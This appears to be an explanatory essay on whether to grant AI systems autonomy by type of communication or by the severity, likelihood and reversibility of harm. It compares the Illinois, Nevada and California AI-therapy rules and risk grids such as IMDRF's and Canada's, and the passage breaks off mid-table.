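# Granting AI autonomy by type of communication or by task risk

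## Two ways to decide what an AI may do alone

An organisation that uses an artificial intelligence (AI) system has to decide how much autonomy to give it, meaning how far it may act or reply without a person approving each step. There are two main kinds of rules for deciding this. A communication-based scheme grants autonomy according to the type of interaction. It allows office work and record-keeping but restricts direct contact with patients, clients or customers. A consequence-based scheme grants autonomy according to how severe, likely and reversible the harm from an error would be.

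A clinic might want software for three tasks. The software would send patients appointment reminders, and it would listen to consultations and draft the clinical notes, as products called ambient scribes do. It would also triage incoming referral letters, sorting them by urgency so that staff can offer the earliest appointments to the patients who need them most.

Under a communication-based scheme, the reminder is office work because, although it reaches the patient, it only concerns logistics. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, a law on AI in therapy, lists reminders as administrative support. Sorting referrals also counts as office work because it involves no exchange with a patient. The note needs a little more care, and might require the patient's consent, because it records what someone said in confidence. A consequence-based scheme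 also treats the reminder as the least risky task, but it treats sorting referrals as the most risky. A wrong reminder usually leads to a missed appointment. A wrong note can mislead the next doctor, though the clinician who was in the room may well spot the mistake. A misread referral letter can leave a seriously ill person waiting for weeks, and the mistake is harder to spot because nobody at the clinic has met that person yet.

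Some evidence from actual use also suggests that actions involving contact with people are not always the riskier ones. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions that an AI takes through other software, and had the company's own model, Claude, score them from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Automatic meeting reminders averaged 1.7 for risk and 7.6 for autonomy. Retrieving and displaying patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy. These scores are a model's estimates of actions seen in isolation, and Anthropic could not tell which actions were simulated, so they give a rough order at best. Still, the reminders scored well below the retrieval of records for risk, whereas a rule based on contact with people would treat the reminders as riskier.

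### Levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design choice about how far developers let an agent (an AI system that can take actions through software tools) operate without its user's involvement. A very capable agent therefore has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a limited one has a lot if it runs calculations in the background all day unwatched. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) instead uses the word for an agent's capacity to operate without outside guidance. Someone writing a rule needs the first sense, because a rule can set when a system must stop and ask but not how capable the system is.

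Feng and colleagues set out five levels, each named after the role that remains for the user:

- Operator: the person plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
- Collaborator: person and agent share the planning and the work, and the person can edit what the agent produces or take over at any time.
- Consultant: the agent leads and asks the person for preferences and direction. The person can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to edit its output or take control.
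- Approver: the agent works alone until it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve or a consequential action that needs the person's agreement.
- Observer: the person can read the activity logs and use an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) adapts these levels to public offices. When an official is the approver, an agent prepares a complete case file and waits for the official's agreement before it writes to the record. When a supervisor is the observer, compliance checks run from end to end and the supervisor reviews the exceptions that the system flags. This observer can intervene, whereas Feng and colleagues give the observer only an off-switch. A rule that uses the term "observer" should therefore specify which controls the person keeps.

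Many rules rely on human review, meaning that a qualified person reads an output and can change or stop it before it takes effect. An observer does not provide this, since the action has usually happened by the time it appears in the log. An approver provides it only if they actually read the output. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of one step. According to *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), frequent or hurried approval requests can also make review worse. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) see a clear risk that people will come to rubber-stamp whatever the AI suggests.

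According to Anthropic, newer users of Claude Code, its programming agent, let it run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to active monitoring. Monitoring may well suit programmers, who can often undo a bad edit, but it is not human review in the sense above. A clinic that relied on it could not take back a letter the agent had already sent.

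### Severity, likelihood and reversibility

Severity is how bad the harm from an error would be. Likelihood is the chance that an error happens and does harm. Reversibility is how far someone can undo the effects. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on handing tasks to AI systems, uses much the same three ideas. It calls severity "criticality", and in place of likelihood it uses "uncertainty", which covers ambiguous inputs and surroundings as well as the chance of success. It counts drafting an email as reversible and sending one to an outsider as irreversible.

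Safin and Balta add that whether an action can be undone depends on the action itself, not on who authorised it. A clinician's approval makes a mistaken letter less likely, but it doesn't make the letter easier to call back. In their examples, a pending case note is reversible because a caseworker can amend it, while a completed filing is hard to reverse because that takes a formal cancellation or an appeal.

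The three measures can give conflicting results for the same task. The clinic's reminder is irreversible once sent, but this hardly matters because the severity is so low. (Anthropic classed only 0.8% of the actions in its sample as irreversible, and its example was an email to a customer.) The referral list looks safer on this measure because staff can reorder it in seconds, but they cannot give back the weeks a patient has already waited. A rule based only on whether an action can be undone in the software will misjudge both tasks. The decision should depend on whether anyone is likely to notice the error before somebody relies on the output.

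### Why rule-makers like categories

The most practical argument for communication categories is that people can check them in advance. In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, the legal theorist Schauer (1991) compares a police officer who may ticket drivers above 55 miles per hour with an officer told simply to "ensure safe driving". The first officer has to measure speed, while the second has to work out what safety requires for each car. A ban on therapeutic communication (exchanges intended to diagnose, treat or address a person's mental health concerns) is closer to the speed limit, because an inspector can look at what a product is built to do before any patient has used it.

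Kaplow (1992), in *Rules versus Standards*, analyses the same contrast in terms of cost. Rules, whose content is set before people act, usually cost more to write, while standards, whose content is set afterwards, tend to cost more for people to interpret and for courts to apply. Kaplow adds that people's conduct is more likely to reflect a rule when they can cheaply work out what it means for them. This matters a good deal for a small clinic, which may have a lawyer to call but is unlikely to employ anyone who can estimate a language model's failure rate.

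Categories also match professional licences. A licence to practise therapy covers harmless sessions as well as dangerous ones, so a rule that keeps AI out of therapy follows a boundary that professionals and their regulators already know. Schauer defends rules largely as devices for allocating power, and under a category rule, the company selling a product and the clinic hoping to save money with it no longer get to judge whether it is harmless.

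Granting autonomy by type of communication also means that nobody has to estimate harm case by case. Regulation is normally based on the assumption that the people it governs can predict the risks of what they do, and Reed and colleagues argue that autonomous AI weakens this assumption. They cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who proposes that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless the system is explainable or transparent. If he is right, people using a risk-based scheme often cannot make the forecasts it requires. Categories still involve some forecasting, because whoever decides that therapy needs more protection than billing is making a cruder forecast, once for everybody.

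Some people would object to an AI therapist even if it never made an error, because they value the human relationship for its own sake. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School tried to separate this kind of objection from doubts about performance, which fade as the technology improves. Their paper, whose abstract appears in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), draws on 23,570 ratings of 940 occupations from a US survey. According to Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, the 2,357 respondents accepted automation for about 30% of the occupations with current AI, and for 58% when they imagined an AI that was cheaper and better than a person. According to a summary by D3 at Harvard, they rejected AI in some roles, including therapists, clergy and childcare workers, however good, fast or cheap it was.

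A consequence-based scheme cannot easily account for this objection unless it counts the loss of the relationship as a harm in itself. The survey supports a fairly narrow restriction, though. It covered whole occupations rather than single exchanges, and 94% to 96% of respondents endorsed AI as a tool that supports human work. Someone who wants a human therapist may be content for software to send reminders.

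### Why others prefer consequences

The case for judging by consequences starts from the rule's purpose, which is to prevent harm. Schauer describes a rule as a generalisation that stands in for its purpose. A minimum driving age of sixteen stands in for responsible driving, but it excludes some careful fifteen-year-olds and admits some reckless adults, so in his terms it is both over-inclusive and under-inclusive. It is still a rule because people follow it even where it gives the wrong result.

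The type of communication is a proxy for the risk of harm in the same way. A rule based on it is over-inclusive when its ban on direct contact stops the clinic's software from telling a patient which entrance to use, and under-inclusive when its permission for office work lets the software rank referrals with nobody checking. A clinic could follow such a rule exactly and still withhold the harmless service and run the dangerous one.

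*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) argues that policy makers should target the activities with the highest risk and spare the others. It quotes a comparison with cars, in which the roads need rules against unsafe driving whether or not a vehicle with some autonomous features counts as a robot. Regulators have largely adopted this approach, at least on paper. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) calls risk-based regulation, which sets duties in proportion to potential harm, the dominant approach to AI governance worldwide.

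Judging tasks by their consequences also allows finer adjustment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that people step in at defined points, depending on each action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and that developers and deployers relax approval requirements once an agent has proved reliable. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI systems, likewise combines the consequence of an error with the AI's record on that type of task. A ban by category can't be adjusted this way, so it treats the best and worst systems alike. Reviewers' attention is also limited. If too many requests make them careless, a clinic does better to have its clinicians check the referral list than every outgoing text.

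Safin and Balta reach a similar position from the engineering side. The more an agent does alone, the fewer chances people have to correct it, so high autonomy is workable only if the agent can affect little. For example, an agent that continuously scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard can run almost unsupervised because it cannot alter any official record. This is less reassuring in a clinic, where a briefing that leaves something out can still mislead its reader.

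All of this depends on someone estimating the harm correctly. Feng and colleagues list as an open question how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval, and people will often find it no easier. Legislators tend to make the estimate once and write it down as a list. The European Union's AI Act sorts systems into four tiers of risk and places whole domains, such as employment and law enforcement, in the high-risk tier. *Bounding the Black Box* reports the criticism that these tiers are predefined and inflexible. People make much the same complaint about communication categories. The similarity fits Schauer's view that rules and case-by-case judgment lie on a continuum and that the real issue is how large the categories are.

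So the disagreement depends on how well the type of communication predicts harm in a given line of work and how well anyone can estimate that harm beforehand, which makes it less a matter of principle than it first appears. Both may differ between a therapy practice, a law office and a call centre.

### Leakage

Tasks also change after someone has classified them. Leakage is what happens when a task permitted under one category comes to do the work of a restricted one. It has three routes:

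- Someone reuses an output for a decision, as when a note drafted for the file becomes the grounds for choosing a treatment.
- A conversation drifts, as when a patient answers a reminder by describing a symptom and the software replies.
- A product gains features, as when an update lets a scheduling tool decide who should be seen first.

Leakage is also a problem for consequence-based schemes, because an estimate of harm goes out of date when the use changes. To deal with new features, Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue each agent a certificate stating the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate. A new tool or operating environment could invalidate the certificate until the developer renewed it. Drift is harder to catch this way because, as Reed and colleagues describe, an agent's behaviour can shift through accumulated interaction, with no update to prompt a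 new review. Reuse is harder still, because the software may not have changed at all when a doctor starts to trust the note.

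## Writing the categories: what AI therapy laws allow and forbid

State laws on AI in therapy regulate it by type of communication, using definitions that licensing departments and courts have to apply to real products. Nevada and Illinois have had such laws since the summer of 2025. California's legislature passed a similar bill in August 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. All three texts are based on the idea that software may do a therapist's paperwork but not the therapy. They differ in how closely the therapist must check the paperwork, and only California's bill treats deciding who needs therapy most urgently as a separate kind of work.

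### The Illinois categories

The Illinois General Assembly's Act became law in August 2025. It divides the work around therapy into three categories:

- Administrative support includes scheduling appointments and sending reminders, processing bills and insurance claims, and drafting general messages about logistics that contain no therapeutic advice.
- Supplementary support is help that is neither administrative nor therapeutic communication. The examples are keeping client records, including therapy notes; analysing anonymised data to follow a client's progress, subject to a professional's review; and finding outside resources or referrals for clients.
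- Therapeutic communication is any interaction in a clinical or professional setting, spoken, written or non-verbal, whose intention is to diagnose, treat or address someone's mental, emotional or behavioural health concerns. Besides guidance and work on treatment plans, the examples include exploring a client's thoughts and feelings, reassuring someone in distress, and giving feedback on behaviour.

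A licensed professional may use AI for administrative and supplementary support, provided they keep "full responsibility for all interactions, outputs, and data use". They may not let it do any of four things:

- make independent therapeutic decisions
- interact directly with clients in any form of therapeutic communication
- generate therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans without the professional's review and approval
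- detect emotions or mental states

The four bans apply only to licensed professionals, but a separate clause covers companies that sell therapy chatbots. It forbids any person or company from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public in Illinois, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it.

The Act requires consent when a professional uses AI for supplementary support and the session is recorded or transcribed. The professional must tell the client in writing how and why they will use AI, and the client must agree in writing and can later withdraw consent. Accepting general terms of use or closing a pop-up window doesn't count as consent. A therapist who types a few points after the session and has software expand them into a note doesn't need consent under this clause, although the software handles much the same confidential information.

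The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support (help from people who have been through similar problems) and public self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. The last exemption depends heavily on how a company describes its product. CalMatters' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (2026) describes a chatbot character called "Psychologist" that presents itself as an expert in empathy and active listening, above a line in smaller type telling users to treat everything it says as fiction. A regulator could decide that this product claims to offer therapy or that it does not.

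The Act's definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians, including psychiatrists, so the four bans do not seem to bind them. Nevada's law and California's bill include psychiatrists by name or by description.

### A definition that excludes its own examples

The Illinois Act defines administrative support as tasks that "do not involve communication", but its examples include appointment reminders and messages about logistics, which are communication. The drafters presumably meant therapeutic communication, the phrase they used to define supplementary support. California's bill uses most of the Illinois definition but replaces "communication" with "psychotherapeutic communication", which removes the contradiction.

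In Illinois itself, the mistake may make little difference. Supplementary support covers any task that assists a licensed professional, involves no therapeutic communication and is not administrative. A reminder that fails the test for administrative support therefore counts as supplementary support, and the therapist may use AI for it on the same terms. The consent clause does not apply either, because sending a reminder does not require recording a session. The most important boundary in the Act is the one around therapeutic communication.

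The same mistake would do more damage in a rule that gave the two categories different amounts of autonomy. If a clinic copied these definitions, let AI do administrative work alone and had a person check all supplementary work, its staff could not tell from the rule whether the reminders needed checking. Drafters can avoid this by testing each definition against its own list of examples.

The boundary around therapeutic communication is unclear in a different way, because it depends on intention. A patient might answer a reminder by writing that they can't face coming in, and the software might reply that it is sorry they are struggling. Reassuring a person in distress is one of the Act's examples of therapeutic communication. But the clinic bought a scheduling tool, and nobody intended the reply as treatment. A rule-writer who wants to settle such cases in advance would do better to specify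 what the software may do when a patient raises a symptom. The rule could, for instance, limit it to sending a fixed message and alerting staff.

### Where Illinois regulates by consequence

Some of the Act's restrictions have little to do with the type of communication. When AI drafts a treatment plan for a therapist, the therapist must review and approve it, even though the AI has no contact with the client. Presumably this is because a bad plan can hurt the client whoever delivers it. The ban on independent therapeutic decisions also applies when the software doesn't communicate with anyone.

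The Act leaves some doubt about where reviewed treatment plans belong. It allows AI only for administrative and supplementary support, and its lists of those tasks don't mention treatment plans. A therapist has to infer from the ban on unreviewed plans that reviewed ones are allowed and count as supplementary support.

The ban on detecting emotions or mental states restricts what the software infers. It is stricter than the rule on treatment plans because it applies even when a professional reviews the output. It could also make patients less safe. If a clinic's messaging system flagged a suicidal reply to a reminder so that somebody could phone the patient, it would be detecting a mental state on a literal reading of the Act. In California, by contrast, a 2025 law called SB 243 requires chatbot platforms to have protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts, according to the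 Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026), an analysis written for the state's legislators. A rule that bans emotion detection should make an exception for such alerts, since missing a suicidal message is among the worst errors the software could make.

Consequences matter again when the state sets a penalty. The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can impose up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing, based on the degree of harm and the circumstances. In Kaplow's terms, the Act uses a rule for the conduct, so therapists know beforehand what is forbidden, and a standard for the penalty, which is decided afterwards. This division seems sensible because therapists don't have to forecast harm, and the department can still penalize advice to stop taking medication more heavily than a stray word of reassurance.

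### Nevada puts notes with the paperwork

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) bars mental health professionals from using AI in connection with providing care directly to a patient. It makes an exception for administrative support, such as scheduling, managing records, billing, analysing data for operational purposes, and organising files or notes about individual sessions. The bill has no category of supplementary support.

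Nevada requires the professional to independently review the accuracy of anything that AI compiles, summarises, analyses or generates for billing or session notes. In Illinois, a therapist is responsible for an AI-drafted note but has no express duty to read it. Nevada's requirement takes consequences into account within the administrative category, because it separates billing and notes from tasks like scheduling, where a mistake usually matters less.

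The law draws this distinction somewhat unclearly, though. It requires review when AI organises session notes but not when AI manages records, even though a session note is a record. A cautious therapist would check both. The law also doesn't list drafting a note as a permitted task, so that permission has to be inferred from the words "without limitation" before the list and from the duty to review what AI has "generated".

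Nevada appears to be stricter than Illinois on treatment plans. Illinois allows AI-generated recommendations and plans after a professional reviews them. Nevada has no similar provision, and drafting a plan is hard to describe as administrative support.

The law bars companies from offering a system "specifically programmed" to provide something that would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. Companies also may not state or imply that their system can provide such care, or call it a therapist, counsellor or doctor. Each violation can cost up to $15,000. Professionals who break the rules on using AI face discipline from their licensing boards instead. Public schools may not use AI to do the mental health work of counsellors, psychologists or social workers. The state's Department of Education must write a policy that includes a way to examine whether the AI these staff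 use is accurate and effective.

The phrase "specifically programmed" probably leaves out general-purpose chatbots, where much of this conversation takes place. OpenAI has reported that about 1.2 million users a week share thoughts of suicide with ChatGPT, according to CalMatters. The Illinois definition of therapeutic communication is similarly limited to interactions in a clinical or professional setting. Because these categories are built around a therapist's job, a person who has the same conversation with a general chatbot at home may have none of the same protection.

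Nevada's law also shows why counts of states that ban AI therapy differ. CalMatters calls Illinois the first state to prohibit AI in therapy services, yet Nevada's restrictions took effect on 1 July 2025, about a month before the Illinois Act. Nevada belongs in a count of bans on therapy products, but a count of laws that define therapeutic communication and forbid it to AI would start with Illinois. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) avoids the problem by listing Illinois, Pennsylvania, Florida and Nevada as states that have "begun to develop laws" in this area.

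### California adds triage

California's bill, SB 903, took its title and much of its wording from the Illinois Act. Senator Steve Padilla introduced it in January 2026. According to the Senate Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development's *SB 903* (2026), the April version barred individuals and companies from using, advertising or offering psychotherapy services, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducted them. It allowed professionals to use AI for limited administrative or supplementary support. The legislature amended the bill several more times before passing it. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026), differs from the Illinois Act in three important ways.

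The bill defines psychotherapeutic communication more narrowly than Illinois does. It omits the Illinois examples of emotional support, reassurance and behavioural feedback, and it drops the broad word "address" from the phrase "diagnose, treat, or address". It also excludes general wellness education. Under this wording, the scheduling tool's sympathetic reply would very likely be allowed. A chatbot that comforts people every night without claiming to treat a disorder would perhaps be allowed too, which is a much larger permission. The bill forbids advertising companion chatbots (programs designed to meet a user's social needs over many conversations) as therapy, but that restricts what companies claim more than what the chatbots do.

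The bill also has a separate category for triage or screening, which it defines as assessing a person's health concerns and symptoms to determine the urgency or clinical nature of their need for psychotherapy, or the appropriate level of care. Neither Illinois's law nor Nevada's mentions triage. An Illinois therapy clinic that wanted software to rank its referrals would have to work out whether the ranking was an "independent therapeutic decision", which the Act doesn't define. Under the California bill, the clinic would have known that the ranking needed a professional's approval.

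Finally, the bill came to require review where Illinois imposes bans. The June version prohibited AI from detecting emotions or assessing how urgently someone needed care. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added the words "without review and approval by a licensed professional" before the whole list of restricted acts. After that, AI could in principle do everything on the list, including making therapeutic decisions, as long as a professional approved.

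Requiring a therapist to approve every message hardly works for conversation, because the therapist might as well write the messages. The bill therefore exempted tools that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had approved or cleared for direct therapeutic communication, provided they also complied with federal health privacy law. The June version had also exempted any AI tool that the FDA or another federal health agency had cleared, as long as the clinic used it as approved. The committee removed this wider exemption because it "swallows" the narrower one.

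An exception for federally cleared products adds a safety judgment to rules based on type of communication, but it may not have allowed many products. The committee notes that the consumer app for Woebot, a therapy chatbot, served roughly 1.5 million people and closed in 2025, partly because of problems with the FDA's marketing authorisation rules. The narrower exception also covered only direct communication. A cleared chatbot could have talked to a patient alone but would still have needed a professional's approval to detect the patient's mental state, and software probably could not treat depression without estimating how depressed someone is.

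The last amendments, on 21 August, added three things that AI could do without approval:

- suggest that a person who expresses serious mental health concerns talk to a licensed professional
- give a standard screening questionnaire, score it by the questionnaire's own rules and send the result to a professional
- schedule appointments, send reminders and give practical information before a visit, as long as this involved no therapy or triage

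The exception for questionnaires applied only if the software did not use the score to assess or advise the patient, or to decide how urgently they needed care. It could add up the answers and report a high total, but it could not move that patient up the waiting list. This boundary between office work and triage is clear, and an auditor could check it by looking at whether the score changes anything before a professional has seen it. But a very worrying score might sit unread for a long time, so a rule that copies this boundary should set a time limit for the professional's review.

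The table sets the final Californian text beside the two laws in force.

| Task | Illinois | Nevada | California's SB 903 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling appointments | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Session notes | Allowed, with written consent if someone records or transcribes the session | Allowed, but the professional must check their accuracy | Allowed, with spoken or written consent if AI records or transcribes the session |
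| Billing | Allowed | Allowed, but the professional must check its accuracy | Allowed |
| Judging how urgently someone needs therapy | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Only with a professional's approval |
| Detecting emotions | Banned | Not mentioned | Only with a professional's approval |
| Therapeutic conversation with a client | Banned | Banned | Only with a professional's approval or an FDA-cleared tool |
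| Penalty | Up to $10,000 per violation | Up to $15,000 per violation for companies; board discipline for professionals | Action by licensing boards |

### Supporters and critics of the California bill

The state associations for psychologists, for marriage and family therapists and for behavioural health agencies sponsored SB 903, along with the National Union of Healthcare Workers. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, the psychologists' and the marriage and family therapists' associations argue that AI tools cannot reliably recognise a crisis or pick up the subtle cues that experienced clinicians learn to detect. They also want only licensed people to provide therapy, because a licensing board can discipline them. In *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, published by his office, Senator Steve Padilla said that AI can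 be a tool for professionals but "cannot be the professional itself".

Better software would weaken the argument about missed cues but not the argument about accountability, because a chatbot would still have no licence to lose. CalMatters reports a further motive, to protect licensed professionals from being displaced by AI. A union can legitimately want that, but the motive gives readers a reason to look carefully at the same groups' claims about which tasks are dangerous.

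The California Hospital Association and the California Medical Association opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it. They argued that licensing laws already prohibit psychotherapy by AI, so the new restrictions would duplicate them and might have unintended effects. They also said the bill did not clearly distinguish tools that replace a clinician's judgment from tools that support it, and would therefore restrict the screening and scheduling software that directs patients to the right care.

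The first of these arguments is weaker than it sounds. The committee quotes a 2024 letter in which the American Psychological Association (APA) warned that chatbots may be escaping licensing laws because they are not human. The APA thought there was a strong legal argument for applying those laws to chatbots, but it did not say that they already applied. The second argument was stronger when the associations made it. The August amendments then resolved the objection about scheduling by expressly allowing it, but only partly resolved the one about screening.

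TechNet, which represents technology companies, continued to object over screening. Its California director, Robert Boykin, told CalMatters that every county in the state is short of behavioural health workers, and that the bill put a "clinician bottleneck" in front of tools that help patients reach care faster. Padilla's office also reports a shortage, and says nearly one-third of Californians live in areas with too few providers. A rule based on consequences would have to weigh the harm of delays caused by review against the harm of a wrong assessment, and knowing the type of communication doesn't help with that comparison.

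The union replied that companies had already moved fastest in this area. It had filed a complaint with state regulators about an online screening tool at Kaiser Permanente, a large health care provider. According to the complaint, patients who think they may have anxiety or depression answer multiple-choice questions, and the tool instantly recommends care and a referral. The union argued that a licensed professional is unlikely to be reviewing the answers that quickly. Kaiser said the tool does not rely on AI for diagnosis, clinical decisions or judgments of medical necessity. Regulators were still investigating in August.

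CalMatters found it unclear whether SB 903 would have covered this tool. The bill defined AI as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and a questionnaire that uses a fixed table to match answers to recommendations might not qualify. A wrong recommendation would pose the same risk to the patient whether or not the tool counted as AI. Benjamin Eichert, the union's director of public policy, complained that the tool was "in a black box". This also weakens the main practical argument for communication categories, which is that an inspector can check a product against them in advance, because the inspector can do so only if the product's owner shows how it works. A rule for triage would be easier to enforce if it covered any automated recommendation about care, whatever technology it used.

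### The veto and what California has instead

LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records that the bill passed the Assembly 74 to 1 on 30 August and the Senate 40 to 0 the next day. Newsom vetoed it on 30 September. According to Azra Bihorac's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), Newsom objected to the breadth of the restrictions, including the requirement that professionals directly approve routine screening determinations. He invited further work on preserving professional judgment without all the bill's requirements.

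The part of SB 903 that went furthest beyond Illinois's law was among the parts the governor singled out. He reportedly objected to requiring approval of each routine result, which doesn't mean that triage is safe to automate. A narrower rule might have let software handle clearly mild cases and required approval only for patients whose answers suggested danger, or for any recommendation that turned someone away. Either version would have needed evidence about how often the software misjudges people.

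Newsom did sign AB 1979, a broader law on AI in health care. It requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgment when software informs a patient's care, and it bars AI from independently performing functions legally reserved for licensed professionals. The test is whether a task requires a licence, so facilities do not have to decide whether a message counts as therapeutic communication. They must still decide what "independently" means, which is hard when a professional approves a hundred results in a minute.

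Newsom also vetoed AB 2575, a bill that would have protected clinicians who override a recommendation from clinical software. He objected that it would have the state's Labor Commissioner rule on clinical standards. As Nonalgorithmic points out, the law now preserves clinicians' judgment but lacks those added protections for clinicians who use it against a system their employer has bought. This matters for any scheme that depends on human review. The final text of SB 903 addressed part of the problem by shielding professionals from discipline under the bill when a violation came solely from a feature they could not control in a tool their employer required. Illinois leaves full responsibility with the professional.

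AB 489, a 2025 California law that also remains in force, forbids companies to imply that a licensed person is providing care that comes from AI. Under another current California rule, clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information must add a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human. This rule applies to a type of communication, but it requires disclosure and lets the clinic decide how much autonomy the software has.

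### Complaints and enforcement

Each measure assigns enforcement to different bodies. In Illinois, the department that licenses professionals investigates violations and sets penalties for both professionals and companies. Nevada divides the work between a state agency, which can sue companies, and the licensing boards. SB 903 would have relied on California's boards. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses family therapists, clinical social workers and counsellors, warned that this would be difficult. If a chatbot provided restricted services without claiming to belong to a particular profession, it would be unclear which board should act. The August amendments let the director of the state's consumer affairs department decide. The board expected the bill to bring in about 150 more complaints a year, an increase of 5%, and asked for a half-time analyst to handle them.

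The board also faulted the bill for requiring a professional to review AI's analysis of client data but not the notes that AI prepared. It recommended written consent for recording because spoken consent leaves less proof in a dispute. The legislature kept spoken consent but required the professional to document it. The board was also unsure how the bill classified apps that teach coping exercises between sessions. These apps offer guidance designed to improve mental health, which sounds like psychotherapeutic communication, but they might also count as self-help materials.

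The board has received few complaints, and its examples all concern therapists who used AI themselves. One therapist used AI to write notes after the client had refused it. Another accidentally pasted a client's identifying details into an AI tool. Both incidents happened in record-keeping, which these laws treat as safer work. So few complaints to one board can't show how common such problems are, and clients are more likely to complain about a therapist they know than about a chatbot outside the board's usual reach. Still, the complaints suggest that permission to use AI for notes should come with rules on consent and on where the data may go.

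In a third complaint, a therapist had used AI to guide their interactions with a client during a session. The software never spoke to the client, so in Illinois its use would probably not count as direct interaction, even though the client would have been hearing the AI's advice. The therapist could also claim to have reviewed and approved each suggestion by choosing to say it aloud, even with only a second or two to think.

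## Ranking tasks by consequence

The AI therapy laws spare a clinic from estimating harm. A consequence-based scheme needs somebody to make that estimate for every task, and governments, regulators and companies have written procedures for doing it. Most go through the same four steps, shown here with the clinic's referral software:

1. Name the decision that the output affects. "Processing letters" won't do, because nobody can judge the harm from an error without knowing what staff do with the result. Here the decision is who gets the earliest appointments.
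2. Judge how bad a wrong decision would be, how likely it is, and whether anyone could notice and undo it in time. A seriously ill patient could lose weeks.
3. Judge how much the output influences the decision. It has a lot of influence if a clerk books straight from the list, and much less if a doctor rereads every letter.
4. Assign a level of risk, with the safeguards that belong to that level.

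In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) combine the second and third steps in a grid of consequence and influence. The consequence rating is based on severity, probability and the chance of detecting an error before it does harm. Influence is how much weight people give the AI's output compared with other evidence.

| | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
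|---|---|---|---|
| High influence | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| Medium influence | Low-medium | Medium | Medium-high |
| Low influence | Low | Low-medium | Medium |

At high risk, a person keeps authority over the decision and the AI only assists. At medium to medium-high risk, a person approves each output before it takes effect. At low to medium risk, the AI works alone while people monitor it and step in when something looks wrong. Medium risk appears in both of the last two groups, so the paper leaves open whether a medium-risk system needs approval for each output or only monitoring, which is the most important boundary for someone writing a rule.

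One of the paper's examples is software that books patients' appointments. The paper rates its consequence as low, because mistakes may cause delays or missed appointments but are unlikely to harm anyone's health directly. With a medium rating for influence, the software is low-medium risk, so it can run alone while staff monitor it.

The influence rating is doubtful. Kandikatla and Radeljić justify it on the grounds that the software makes no safety-critical decisions, but that concerns consequence, not influence. If the software books the slot by itself, no other evidence affects the booking, so its influence is high by their own definition. The risk then becomes medium, and it is unclear whether a person must approve each booking. The low consequence rating is also plausible only if someone else has already decided how urgent each patient is, since scheduling can harm people when it determines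 how long they wait.

### The grid for medical software

Medical regulators have used a similar grid for longer. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, through which national regulators coordinate their rules, published it in 2014 for software that is itself a medical device. The grid combines the seriousness of the patient's condition with the significance of the information the software provides. Its categories range from I, for software with the least potential impact on patients, to IV, for software with the most.

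| Condition | Treats or diagnoses | Drives clinical management | Informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

The framework counts triage as driving clinical management, so software that ranked referrals for a life-threatening disease would probably belong in category III, even though it never communicated with patients. It would belong in category I if it only ranked patients with minor complaints.

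The grid leaves out how often the software is wrong. A very accurate program and an inaccurate one get the same category if they have the same purpose, and regulators look at accuracy later, when they ask the manufacturer for evidence. This makes the category easier to assign in advance, but a good record can't lower it. In January 2025 the forum added guidance on describing a product's intended use and its software-specific risks, both of which affect the category an assessor would choose.

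Appointment software usually doesn't reach the grid. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed software for the administrative support of a health facility from the definition of a medical device, and it names appointment schedules as an example. The law therefore excludes some products based on their function, before anyone considers what an error in them would do.

### Canada's four impact levels

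Canada's federal government has ranked its own software by consequence since 2019. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds federal departments that use software to make or support administrative decisions affecting someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Before using a system, a department must complete a questionnaire and publish the result.

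The current questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The department's score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four levels applies. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* gives the number of outside experts who must examine the system at each level. The other duties in the table come from the 2023 text of the directive.

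| Level | Score | Typical impact | Final decision | Outside experts | Approval to operate |
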